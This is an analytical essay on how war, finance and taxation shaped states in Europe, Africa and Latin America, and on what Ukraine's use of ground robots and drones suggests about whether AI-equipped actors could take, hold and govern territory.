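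The supplier of a freely downloadable AI model can't take it back. A patron can cripple a client's army within months by stopping arms deliveries, but a downloaded model keeps working as long as its owner has computers and electricity. However, the owner's rivals can download it too, and it doesn't pay soldiers or replace lost drones.

AI would probably affect Tilly's bargain mainly by supplying expertise, which is one of the things a ruler's allies could threaten to withdraw. A ruler whose software did the work of engineers, analysts and accountants would depend less on those professions, but just as much on his lenders. Drones supplied by a patron are therefore close to what Tilly described, while downloadable models are a weaker version of it.

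The Loop's *What Ukraine and Russia might look like after the war* argues that states in severe wars always have to extract more resources at home, even with foreign finance, and must eventually repay their debts. If that is right, foreign supply does most to free a ruler from dependence on taxpayers when the threat is mild, as it has been for most African governments.

### Three movements that won

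Fixed borders may not matter so much if the important thing is how fighters get their money. Jüde's *Making or un-making states* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2022) tested this idea on three African independence movements that took power in the early 1990s. If war builds organizations at all, it should have done so in movements that won. Jüde examined how each movement had paid for its war and what sort of organization it had become before it took power.

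The South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO), which fought South African rule in Namibia, relied on rents, income that needs little cooperation from the population. Communist states supplied an estimated 60 percent of its funds, and Western governments sent mostly humanitarian aid. SWAPO never controlled territory in Namibia, and its organization existed mainly on paper. When fighters at its bases in Zambia mutinied in 1976 over corruption and poor supplies, the Zambian army surrounded them. Between 1,600 and 2,000 men, about half of SWAPO's force, ended up in prisons and detention camps. SWAPO still came to power after a diplomatic settlement and an election.

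In north-western Somalia, the Somali National Movement at first depended on Ethiopian support. When it lost that support in 1988, it turned to the elders of the Isaaq clan, who collected money, distributed food and found recruits. The movement could gather several thousand fighters but couldn't feed them for more than a few days. It became the first government of Somaliland in 1991, failed to set up a working administration, and soon split into warring factions.

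The Eritrean People's Liberation Front had neither a patron nor intermediaries. After breaking with its main foreign fundraiser in 1975, it set up village committees that displaced the traditional authorities, and it later ran its own farms, workshops, schools and clinics. At its peak it had 95,000 fighters from a population of at most 3 million. When it captured the Eritrean capital in 1991, about 12,000 of its members were already doing administrative work, and they became the core of the new state's civil service.

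Jüde concludes that armed movements become state-like only when they rely on direct extraction, a term that here covers more than taxing households. The Eritrean front's tax revenue came mainly from customs on the Sudanese border. The front also received up to 25 million dollars a month from Eritreans abroad, whose regular payments were voluntary until 1991, and it captured many of its weapons from Ethiopian garrisons. It was distinctive because its own staff collected the money, whereas elders did so in Somaliland, where money also came from emigrants.

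The causation could partly run the other way, because SWAPO could hardly tax Namibians while it held no ground in Namibia. The timing in Eritrea supports Jüde's explanation, since the front formed its first committees in the year it lost its funding, two years before it captured several cities. But three cases can't rule out other causes. Jüde calls the study a plausibility probe and grants that political aims or imitation of other movements may also have mattered.

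The aftermath of the wars also complicates the lesson. Somaliland's next government took office in 1993, began collecting taxes and set up a basic administration, and the territory has been largely peaceful since 1997. Jüde thinks the movement's roots in clan society helped. Eritrea ended up with a strong but severely repressive state. Taxation also doesn't guarantee that an armed group will survive. Armed groups have taxed civilians in many places, including eastern Congo, and two of the most highly organized, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Islamic State, lost their territory to stronger enemies.

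### Did Africa's older wars build states?

The movements Jüde studied fought within living memory, but European states took centuries to form. Dincecco and colleagues looked for effects over that longer period. They assigned 1,654 conflicts fought between 1400 and 1799, including 807 in Europe and 229 in sub-Saharan Africa, to the modern countries where they took place. For each country, they calculated the share of years with a war on its territory.

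They then compared this share with two recent outcomes. One was the proportion of tax revenue that came from income taxes between 1990 and 2014, since income taxes take more administration than customs. The other was the share of years from 1950 to 2000 that the country spent in civil war. The comparisons allow for continent, geography and population density in 1500. The table gives the change in each outcome that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in past warfare. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely countries differ.)

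| Recent outcome | Europe, Asia and North Africa | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Income taxes as a share of all taxes | 0.36 standard deviations higher | 0.29 higher, but very uncertain |
| Share of years in civil war | No clear difference | 1.55 standard deviations higher |

Dincecco and colleagues conclude that past wars left fiscally stronger states both in sub-Saharan Africa and elsewhere, but left peaceful states only elsewhere. The African tax result is weak evidence because it is not clearly different from zero, though it is not clearly different from the result elsewhere either. The civil war result is large, but it is no longer statistically significant in the main comparison when they leave out Angola.

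The measurements are also rough. Historians have probably recorded African raids less completely than European campaigns. The data count each war only where it took place, so they can't be used to measure how England's invasion of France in 1475 affected England's own taxes.

*State History and Contemporary Conflict* finds less conflict today in African regions where states have existed for longer, which suggests that a long history of government had a different legacy from a long history of war. If both findings are right, war and state building were less closely connected in Africa than in Europe, as one would expect where armies fought for captives.

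### Many machines and few administrators

Drones and automated surveillance could make it much cheaper to watch a distant road or attack a rival who controls it. That would remove part of the cost that Herbst thought had kept African rulers close to their capitals. But the distant district would be no richer, and someone would still have to decide what each person owes, hear complaints and deal with people who refuse to pay. AI could do much of the paperwork, though it is less clear that it could replace the Eritrean front's village organizers, who persuaded people to fight and contribute.

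An actor with many machines and few administrators would therefore have good reason to seek sources of revenue that need few staff, such as a mine, a port, a foreign patron or local notables who collect on its behalf. Jüde's cases suggest that it would then build little organization of its own. If it is already a recognized government, secure borders may let it continue with little organization for decades.

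The rule that protects existing states also blocks new ones, so a faction or armed group without recognition gains more by taking over a government than by carving out a territory. It also gets the government's customs posts, aid and at least some of its officials, which are much of what an actor short of administrators lacks.

In a real case, the most informative moment would be when an actor loses an outside source of money or weapons, as the Eritreans did in 1975. An actor that responds by appointing its own tax collectors and extending services to the people they tax is under pressure to build a state, while one that finds another patron is not. It would also help to know whether any neighbour was able and willing to annex the territory. A seat at the United Nations is poor evidence of state capacity, since Zaire held one throughout its years of weak government. Drone footage of a remote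 district can also mislead, because an actor may be able to see and strike a place where it has never collected taxes.

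## What Latin American wars show about loans, customs and victory

Latin American governments fought many wars in the nineteenth century and paid for them largely with customs duties, loans and newly printed money. These wars are evidence of what rulers do when they have to fight a serious war with money they can raise easily. Most African governments since independence can't provide that evidence because they have faced little danger of conquest. Scholars disagree about whether the Latin American wars strengthened states despite being funded this way. The dispute matters for actors that use AI because some may have investors, foreign patrons or online income that would let them fight without taxing anyone.

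### Blood and debt

Centeno argues that the wars came too soon after independence and that governments had other ways to pay for them. In the eleven countries he studied, armies and debt payments often took more than 70 percent of the budget, much as in the warring states of Europe, but domestic taxation hardly grew. Customs duties supplied about three-quarters of the Brazilian government's ordinary income in the 1850s and 1860s and in some years more than 90 percent of Argentina's, compared with roughly a third in Britain. A few soldiers in the main ports could collect these duties, and landowners preferred them to a land tax because they shifted the burden to consumers. Taxes on wealth and production made up less than 4 percent of Brazil's ordinary revenue even in wartime.

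When customs revenue fell short, governments borrowed or printed money. In the War of the Triple Alliance (1864 to 1870), Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay fought Paraguay. Brazil borrowed £5 million in 1865 and increased the money in circulation from 29 million to 151 million milréis by 1870. Argentina took on almost £19 million of debt between 1865 and 1876. European rulers had also borrowed for their wars, but many later taxed their subjects to repay the lenders. Centeno writes that "the fiscal reckoning never came" in Latin America.

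Even governments that wanted to tax lacked the means. Brazil attempted a census in 1851 and 1852, but almost every social group suspected it was a list for new taxes or conscription, and the government gave up. Ecuador's treasury still had not mastered double-entry bookkeeping in the 1850s.

Latin American governments also lacked allies at home. Landowners generally feared the poor and the Indian population more than a foreign army, which would probably leave their property alone. In 1880, as Chilean troops marched on Lima, Peru's finance minister proposed a small tax on capital to pay the soldiers in the field, but couldn't get it approved. The government then asked the public for a loan of 10 million soles and received 1 million, mostly from ordinary people.

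Centeno's 2002 book, also called *Blood and Debt*, describes Latin America's wars as few and limited. One of its chapters, *Making the State*, compares the dates of the wars with when governments ended regional revolts, took censuses and acquired railways. Most of these changes came at least a decade after the major wars and coincided with a boom in exports. Argentina's railways, for instance, served farmers who sold abroad and were not planned by a general staff. Centeno says he can't tell how much trade strengthened the state and how much a stronger state made the trade possible.

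The wars may have been limited because governments were weak. In *The Peaceful Century*, Centeno describes the lack of state authority and the rarity of international war as causing each other.

### When the loan falls due

Tilly thought that rulers who needed their subjects' money often had to share power with them. The political scientist Didac Queralt, in *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*, uses the same bargain to explain why wartime taxes last. Once taxpayers have a say in how the government spends their money, they have a reason to keep paying after the war.

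A foreign loan lets a ruler put that bargain off. If he later repays the loan from taxes, as Britain did with its war debts, he has to build the tax system after all. If he stops paying, the lenders may forgive the debt or accept something other than tax revenue, and the war then adds nothing lasting to his ability to tax. For example, during the War of the Pacific (1879 to 1883), in which Chile fought Peru and Bolivia, the Peruvian dictator Nicolás de Piérola sold the national railways to foreign holders of Peru's debt.

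So the terms on which a borrower settles its debts matter more than whether the money is foreign. Queralt studied wars around the world since 1816 and concludes that the global capital market of the nineteenth century weakened the link between war and state building.

The governments that most need to build a tax system may be the most likely to avoid building one. Goldstein and Magiya (2026), in *How Much War Builds a State*, call this a "capacity trap", in which a state with little control over its revenue gives up future income to pay for its current war. Their cases are the Ottoman Empire and France before the Revolution, so the trap is not unique to Latin America.

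### States built for trade

In *Latecomer State Formation*, Mazzuca distinguishes state formation, in which a government consolidates a territory and monopolizes force there, from state building, in which it becomes able to provide public goods throughout that territory. Scholars often confuse the two. Most Latin American countries completed state formation between 1850 and 1875. They were then states by Tilly's definition, but they had little capacity.

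Mazzuca explains this by how their leaders gained control. European rulers fought to subdue local magnates, but Latin American leaders bargained with local strongmen because they faced no comparable threat of invasion and could grow rich from exports if the country was at peace. They even chose which provinces to include based on whether each would add to their political support. The strongmen received positions in the new institutions and used them to protect their own power, which later blocked attempts to build state capacity. An actor that wins over governors and militia leaders may therefore gain a country with little fighting but be unable to tax it afterwards.

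Schenoni summarizes the explanations of other scholars who play down the role of war. Marcus Kurtz emphasizes free labour and elites' willingness to delegate authority. Ryan Saylor points to commodity booms and competition among elites. Hillel Soifer points to liberal elites who governed from a single dominant city and could post their own officials to the provinces.

### Schenoni's reply

Schenoni agrees that Latin America fell behind in the twentieth century partly because it had so few wars. He thinks the nineteenth century was different. By the count in Schenoni's 2021 article, Latin American states fought 8 international wars between 1820 and 1914 and European states 11, but the Latin American ones lasted 25 months on average rather than 6 and killed a much larger share of the population. (In a later post on the blog Broadstreet, he writes that Latin America had almost twice as many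 wars as Europe, so the comparison depends heavily on which wars one counts.)

Schenoni also doubts that outside money paid for the wars. In his post for Cambridge University Press, he writes that about half of the states at war were in default on their debts or under naval blockade, and so would have struggled to borrow or collect customs. He found that during militarized disputes, in which one state threatened or used force against another, loans and tariff revenue did not rise, but currencies lost an average of 20 percent of their value. Inflation takes purchasing power from everyone who holds the currency, so he treats it as a domestic tax. Coups and civil wars also became two to three times as likely, and governments had to suppress them. He concludes that war did set off the extraction-coercion cycle.

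This doesn't quite refute Centeno, who also described inflation as a tax and thought it might have given governments a reason to centralize. Many of the disputes in Schenoni's test were minor. A government may print money in a border crisis but borrow in London for a long war, as Brazil did in 1865. Inflation is also a poor substitute for a tax office, because a government that controls the currency can use it without recording what anyone earns or owns.

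His reply centers on what happens after a war. Politicians and officials in the capital usually wanted a stronger state, while provincial landowners, warlords and churchmen wanted to keep their autonomy. A foreign enemy gave the capital a chance to raise revenue and enlarge the army. These gains were provisional, because the provinces had accepted them only for the emergency.

Victory made the new wartime institutions permanent. Opponents of the war looked like traitors, many provincial leaders joined the winning side, and the army became a powerful defender of central government. Parties still fought over who should rule, but they now accepted a strong state. Defeat discredited the people who had run the war. Their opponents took power, dismantled the new institutions and arranged politics so that nobody could easily rebuild them. In this account, even a victorious government cuts its army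 and struggles to impose new taxes after the war, but the coalition behind it survives.

### Paraguay and Argentina

In 1859, Paraguay seemed to have better prospects than Argentina. Its government owned 90 percent of the land, controlled most trade, and ran a foundry that made cannon and railway track. Only about 40 percent of its revenue came directly or indirectly from foreign trade, and it had no foreign debt when the war began. Argentina was divided. Buenos Aires refused to accept the constitution, and the Paraguayan president's son came to mediate.

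Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, declared war on Brazil in December 1864 and drew in Argentina a few months later by sending troops across its territory. His army of about 40,000 men was at first larger than those of all three opponents combined. In 1866 he beat the allies at Curupaití, and by Schenoni's account they came close to surrender. The defeat set off a revolt in the Argentine provinces that tied down half of Argentina's army. If the war had ended there, the theory predicts that Argentina would have broken up again and Paraguay would have grown stronger.

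The allies instead took the river fortress of Humaitá in 1868, which virtually decided the war. That year, politicians from Buenos Aires and the provinces agreed on a president, Domingo Sarmiento, who belonged firmly to neither side. The party that formed during his presidency governed until 1916. The army that came back from Paraguay was strong enough to defeat Buenos Aires in 1880, and the government then put the city under federal control and abolished the provincial militias.

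Paraguay lost much of its population and, with it, the people who had run the state. When the last occupying troops left in 1876, assassins killed the president, a former president and a leading candidate. The army had shrunk from 70,000 men at its peak to 2,500, whose pay still took a fifth of the budget. Governments sold off the public land in the 1880s, and both parties that emerged favoured a minimal state. By 1900 Paraguay had 240 kilometres of railway, compared with 16,767 in Argentina.

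Paraguay was the more capable state and still lost, which counts against the idea that war selects for capacity. It had built that capacity beforehand without fighting a war, which supports Centeno's view that organization has to come first. Schenoni answers that most of the gap between the two countries opened over the decades after 1870, so destruction can't have caused it directly. But a country that has lost so many of its people may take decades to recover even if nobody loses faith in the state.

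### How strong is the evidence?

To test the argument more widely, Schenoni compared 18 Latin American countries between 1865 and 1913. He measured how railway mileage and government revenue per person changed in countries that had lost a war, relative to countries that had not, over the same years. This comparison isolates the effect of defeat only if both groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. Schenoni argues that they would have, because chance decided the key battles and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

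| What the comparison allows for | Railways after defeat | Revenue per person after defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between countries and years | 1,719 miles fewer | 41% lower |
| The same, plus exports, army size and other factors | 391 miles fewer | 17% lower |
| Those other factors and the previous year's level | 12 miles fewer | 2% lower |

(The article gives the first two revenue figures as 70 and 20 percent, apparently because of a sign error in converting the coefficients.) The bottom row shows the loss in a single year. About 87 percent of each year's revenue shortfall carries over into the next, so repeated losses of 2 percent add up to roughly 16 percent, close to the figure in the row above.

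Schenoni also estimated how Paraguay would have developed without its defeat, using a weighted average of other Latin American states that resembled Paraguay before the defeat. By this estimate, an undefeated Paraguay would have had over 250 more miles of railway and three times the revenue two decades after the war.

The regressions include only four wars that Latin American countries lost, with six losing countries in total, so the results rest on few cases. The data begin in 1865, after the war with Paraguay had started, so they include no prewar years for Paraguay. The railway result comes largely from Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, which had by far the longest networks and all won their wars, though Schenoni reports that it also holds for railway density. Researchers who reran the analysis with more conventional models found that the results depended on his modelling choices.

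Gachet and Baquero-Mendez (2026), in *Victory, Institutions, and State Formation in Latin America*, reanalysed the same data for 14 countries and found no stable effect on railways. Defeat did reduce revenue, especially where colonial rulers had relied heavily on forced labour in mines and plantations. If they are right, defeat does most damage to states whose institutions were already weak.

The historical record is also disputed. Schenoni writes that Chile introduced an income tax during the War of the Pacific, whereas Centeno writes that its legislature repeatedly failed to impose one. Victory gave Chile the nitrate fields, and by 1900 nitrate and iodine provided half of its revenue. Schenoni counts this as extraction, since controlling smuggling and collecting duties was hard for any government of the time. Centeno sees a state that grew without having to tax its own citizens. He also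 found that after their countries' defeats, some rich Bolivians and Mexicans became more willing to pay for a state that could protect them, so defeat did not simply turn people against the state.

Schenoni attributes the recovery of Germany and Japan after 1945 to the Cold War, which put them on a new front line and gave the victor a reason to help them rebuild. That is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to disprove, because he could explain any loser's recovery by pointing to a new threat. It seems safest to conclude that victory can preserve what a government built during a war and defeat can destroy it, but that neither has much effect on a government that built nothing.

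### Fighting on investors' money

An AI-enabled actor with outside money could easily avoid building a tax system. If it raises money by selling shares, its investors have no right to repayment, so it could lose all their money without ever having to tax anyone. If it borrows against a mine or a port, the lender could take that asset instead of being repaid from taxes. Only a debt that it must service from regular revenue would push it to set up a tax office.

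Online income, such as from software sales or fraud, resembles Argentina's customs duties because it needs few collectors and arrives through a few channels. Naval blockades in 1827, 1839 and 1846 each caused a fiscal crisis in Argentina, and banks, payment companies and cloud providers could cause one for an actor that depended on online income by cutting it off. Argentina could at least print money, but a company or an armed group can't do that unless people have to use its currency, so losing outside income might force it to start taxing sooner or to stop fighting.

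An actor whose software did all the paperwork might still collect little tax. Peru's finance minister failed in 1880 because people with money refused to pay, not because he lacked records. A better estimate of their wealth might only have made them resist harder.

Defeat would probably hurt most actors by driving away people they depend on. Investors could stop paying, officials could leave, and local leaders who had joined a likely winner could change sides. An AI-controlled actor might keep its tax records and procedures through a defeat that would drive human officials from office, but it would still need taxpayers to believe that resistance was pointless or that they got something in return for paying. Schenoni's theory covers wars between states, so applying it here is a stretch, but it does suggest that an early victory could be worth more than the land it brings, and that a single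 early defeat could undo a tax system that had looked secure.

In a real case, a large debt falling due would be as informative as the loss of a patron, because it would show whether the actor taxes its own supporters or hands over assets instead. After a war, it would help to know whether the new taxes and the officials who collect them are still in place several budgets later, particularly if the actor lost. Wartime tax laws are poor evidence. Argentina's early governments, for example, had a tax on capital that nobody obeyed. Rising revenue can also mislead if it comes from an export boom or a captured mine.

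## Whether machines can take ground and keep it

The rulers in the European, African and Latin American cases took land with armies of people. An actor using AI might try to take land with many machines and few soldiers, and the war in Ukraine is the best test so far of whether that works. Ukraine's robots have taken a few positions and defended at least one for weeks, but people steered nearly all of the robots, and soldiers still did most of the work of holding ground. None of this evidence concerns ruling civilians, which an actor has to do before it can tax them regularly.

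### Five tasks

Reports of fighting often use "control" to mean several different things. The table separates four military tasks and adds policing, which a state also needs.

| Task | What the actor does | Example: a village on a main road |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying | Kills people or wrecks equipment | A drone blows up a supply truck |
| Denying | Makes a place too dangerous for an opponent to use | Drivers stop taking the road |
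| Seizing | Drives out or captures the defenders | Attackers take the last defended house |
| Holding | Keeps the place against attempts to retake it | The garrison is still there months later |
| Policing | Enforces rules among the people who live there | Someone investigates thefts and makes residents pay taxes |

Denying a place to an enemy is easier than holding it because the actor doesn't have to be there. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), both armies on the Ukrainian front can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the line. They deny much of this strip to each other, but neither can effectively govern it.

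Armies say they hold a position even when no civilians are left there, but a ruler who wants revenue from a territory must also police the people who live in it.

### Forty-five days at an intersection

In the summer of 2025, one Ukrainian robotic vehicle armed with a heavy machine gun defended a contested intersection for 45 days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives this date, while the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* puts the mission in late 2025. According to an article from the think tank CEPA, the brigade only reported the mission that December, which probably explains the later date.

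A person operated the robot remotely while drones overhead watched for Russian movement and relayed targets. None of the three accounts credits AI with any of the decisions. No soldier stayed at the position, but the robot needed maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times during the mission.

This is the best evidence that a machine can hold a position in the narrow military sense. But it comes from the unit that used the robot, and one success doesn't show how often similar attempts fail. The robot also depended on an army's drone pilots and repair crews. If a group without them had used the same robot, its machine gun would have stopped working after a few days.

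### The surrender announced in April

On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only ground robots and drones. The Russian soldiers surrendered, and UNITED24 Media quotes him calling it the first such capture of the war. Experts told The Moscow Times (2026) that the statement was mainly a public relations move, although unmanned systems were already changing tactics.

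It may not have been the first. CEPA describes robots and drones clearing a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk in February without any Ukrainian soldier entering the battlefield. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes an earlier assault, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, that used dozens of ground robots and drones and needed human operators.

The April capture probably depended on remote control too. According to RAND's commentary, published the same week, people still steer most ground robots by radio or fibre-optic cable, and the robots' autonomy tends to cover specific jobs such as highlighting enemy positions.

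The defenders also made this capture easier by surrendering. CEPA points out that a soldier hiding in a basement is hard to find or kill from the air, and clearing him out has usually required infantry. Robots that can frighten a garrison into surrendering may therefore fail against one that stays put.

### Thirty thousand missions a month

Zelensky said in the same speech that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions since the start of the year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ukraine’s all-robot land attack captures Russian position in historic first*. The defence ministry's monthly figures, listed in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, add up to 24,543 for January to March, so his number was, if anything, low. The monthly total reached 25,143 in August. It reached 31,398 in October, according to Farrell (2026), *Ukraine's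 ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*.

Very few of these missions involved taking ground. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) found that about 95 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks were deliveries or evacuations of the wounded, and only 2 percent were combat. UNITED24 Media counted only dozens of assaults among roughly 111,000 missions in the first eight months of 2026.

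The totals also leave out failures. Ukraine's battlefield software logs successful missions and awards units points that they can exchange for equipment. Units therefore have a reason to report as many successes as they can, although the system is supposed to verify each one.

Deliveries still matter to an actor with few soldiers, because carrying food and ammunition to the front takes many people and exposes them to attack. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. But robot losses are heavy. One brigade reported losing two to five a day, and Ukraine lost six trying to rescue one trapped soldier before a seventh brought him back.

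Russia's robots are just as exposed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) covers January to mid-September, and by late November the claimed total had passed 4,000. But Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that Ukraine's General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. One count may include robots that drones hit but didn't destroy. Both counts are Ukrainian claims about Russian losses.

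### Operation Vivaldi

The largest test of robots in an offensive was Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps pushed Russian forces back from the town of Lyman between March and October 2026. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) puts the recaptured area at about 34 square miles (88 square kilometres). *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, puts it at more than 176 square kilometres. That figure matches the corps' claims for the separate phases.

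In this operation, heavy drones carried armed ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, and according to 24 Канал the robots then moved towards preset targets on their own. Revishvili (2026), in *Must-read*, quotes the corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, as saying that his troops broke strongpoints with old Soviet armoured carriers converted into explosive robots.

*Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) emphasizes that soldiers then had to ride in and hold the ground. They could do so because Ukraine had first countered Russia's drones. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) reports the view of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that armoured vehicles reached the Russian fortifications unharmed because Ukraine had the stronger drone force there. Biletskyi also credits deception,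 which led the Russians to commit their reserves in the wrong place.

The corps has good reason to advertise its robots, but it still says that "wars are won by infantry" and that robots go first to protect the infantry (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*).

### Twenty-eight armed robots

In early November 2026, the same corps reportedly attacked Russian positions near Lyman with 28 armed robots and no infantry. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried anti-tank weapons, and eight were meant to drive up to the enemy and explode. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes these numbers to Russian Telegram channels, which also claimed that Russian forces had repelled the attack.

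24 Канал reports that people controlled the robots remotely, and that the Russians stopped them with bombs dropped from the air and with first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won but expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of these robots and a later attack could succeed.

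He may be right about seizing a position, since an attacker that loses only machines can keep trying for as long as its factories and budget allow. But holding a trench would be harder than reaching it once, because the robots that got through would have to stay where Russian drones could keep attacking them.

The result is also less informative about weaker opponents. Russia has a large army with plenty of drones and jammers, while many governments have rural police posts with neither. Twenty-eight armed robots might well succeed against such a post.

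### How much of this was AI

AI does a small but growing share of the work. In October 2026 a Ukrainian regiment sent a robot on a 20-kilometre supply run. An operator drove 1.4 kilometres of the route and the robot's software drove the rest. Another system had scanned the route with lasers beforehand, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). The regiment hopes that one person will eventually supervise several vehicles.

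Truly autonomous systems are still unusual in combat. Most systems called autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles, Bidochko writes, and the head of one robotics company estimates that no more than 1 percent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. Each extra drone generally needs another operator, so moving soldiers out of danger doesn't necessarily reduce the number needed.

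An AI system could change this without better robots if it did the operator's job from a distant computer, watching the same video and sending the same commands. An AI-controlled actor would then need far fewer pilots, but it would still depend on the communications link to the robot. Since mid-2026, Russia has jammed the frequencies that Ukraine's Starlink satellite terminals use, and even without jamming the connection often can't carry continuous video from a combat robot. Putting the AI on the robot avoids the need for this link but, as RAND notes, makes each robot more expensive and complex.

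Repairs need people too. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes workshops of ten to twelve engineers in each unmanned systems battalion, who fix robots within hours and change the robots' frequencies when the Russians find a new way to jam them. AI could help with diagnosis and software, but people still have to do physical repairs in the field, such as replacing a track.

### Forecasts of fewer infantry

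Some Ukrainians expect robots to replace a large share of front-line soldiers. Biletskyi told CEPA that robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by as much as 30 percent in 2026. A separate figure, a 30 percent reduction in casualties, is the upper estimate of a model that the General Staff made in 2024, according to Bidochko, although it circulates as an observed result. Yuliia Trybushna of the manufacturer NUMO Robotics said that replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year.

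Trybushna's company sells robots, but her estimate still shows how far away that goal is. Ukraine's industry delivered 15,000 robots in 2025, and Zelensky's target for 2026 was at least 50,000. CEPA puts the price of a basic robot at $30,000 and one with a heavy machine gun at about $50,000, so her fleet would cost between $4.5 billion and $10 billion a year. A medium-sized state with foreign help might afford that, though an actor with a shorter front and a weaker enemy would need far fewer robots.

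Small numbers of soldiers already hold long stretches of the front line in Ukraine. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres in some sectors, with drones, minefields and artillery providing much of the defence. The National (2026) reported in May that Ukraine had been able to withdraw its troops from parts of the front. These reports are the best argument that machines can hold ground with few people.

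Ukraine thinned its lines partly because it was short of soldiers, though. Many front-line units are at only 50 to 60 percent of full strength. Thin lines also let small groups of Russians slip into towns, and according to the Atlantic Council's article, soldiers then have to clear them out. The article also cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, who thinks robots already save lives but can't yet replace people at scale.

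RAND likewise expects robots to do more in supporting roles than as infantry for the foreseeable future, because they depend on a communications link and can't climb or wade as people can. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote in April that Ukraine needed soldiers to clear trenches and hold ground. In CNN's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, compared ground robots to tanks without infantry and thought they would struggle to hold territory.

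Most of these doubts predate September 2026, when Ukraine made Operation Vivaldi public, but the operation supports them because its robots cleared the way for soldiers, who then held the ground. A soldier in the 3rd Assault Brigade told CEPA, "Where there is no Ukrainian infantry, the enemies will be". The doubts about terrain and links may weaken as the technology improves, but it will take longer to remove the need for someone to search buildings, take prisoners and deal with the remaining residents.

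### Drones in the hands of armed groups

Flying drones have spread much more widely than ground robots. ACLED, an organization that records political violence, counted 469 non-state armed groups, including gangs and drug cartels as well as insurgents, that had used drones in at least one attack in the five years to 2025. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025.

ACLED counted one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333. The totals differ, but both rise steeply. ADF Magazine reports that insurgents in Africa carried out nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before. Two groups in Mali were responsible for more than half.

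Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state actors happened in the Middle East and North Africa. But a group doesn't need a rich patron to start using drones. Bata and Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available knowledge and improvised workshops.

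These counts measure how many groups can destroy things from the air, not how much land they hold. They don't measure AI use either, since a pilot with a cheap video link can carry out such attacks without it. Where drones have helped take land, they have done so alongside soldiers. In Sudan's civil war, drone-related deaths rose sevenfold in 2025 to at least 2,670, and an ACLED analyst said in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) that drones were "enabling ground offensives and weakening enemy defenses". Both sides get their drones through foreign suppliers.

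### Breaking a government's control and replacing it

An armed group can stop a government from working in an area even if the group couldn't govern it. Suppose tax collectors, teachers and police make 100 trips a month into a rural district. If the group attacks two of the trips, the rest of the staff may refuse to go, even though the other 98 were safe. If they do refuse, the government has lost the district, and the group needed only a few drones and someone to watch the road.

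To collect the taxes itself, the group has to send its own people on the same roads, where the government's drones can attack them. Each side can then keep the other's officials out, so nobody governs the district. Cheap drones may therefore produce more places like the strip between the Ukrainian and Russian armies, at least until one side can protect its officials. Even a group that wins outright may be unable to govern, as the Somali National Movement found in 1991.

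Policing needs abilities that the robots in Ukraine have never had to use. They fought enemy soldiers, whom they could kill or force to surrender. Someone policing a town has to find out who committed a theft, judge whether a witness is lying and use no more force than necessary. Residents can withhold information or help the other side, and they are more likely to do so after a machine has shot the wrong person.

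Ukraine is also retaking its own territory, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem. It already has courts, police and local officials to send into a village once the fighting is over. A new actor would have to create or capture all of them.

When Ukrainian officials do mention civilians, they cite them as a reason to limit what robots may do. One official told Defense One, in remarks that Small Wars Journal quotes, that letting robots decide to kill would be very dangerous because children and elderly people still live in the areas where Ukraine is fighting. An actor with fewer scruples might ignore this danger and rule by terror. Armed drones could probably keep people off the streets, but people who are afraid to leave home produce little to tax.

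AI may be more useful for policing as software than as a weapon. It could search camera footage, translate complaints or detect that a shopkeeper's declared income doesn't match his deliveries. Ukraine's use of robots doesn't show how well this would work on an unwilling population, because the robots have mostly carried supplies.

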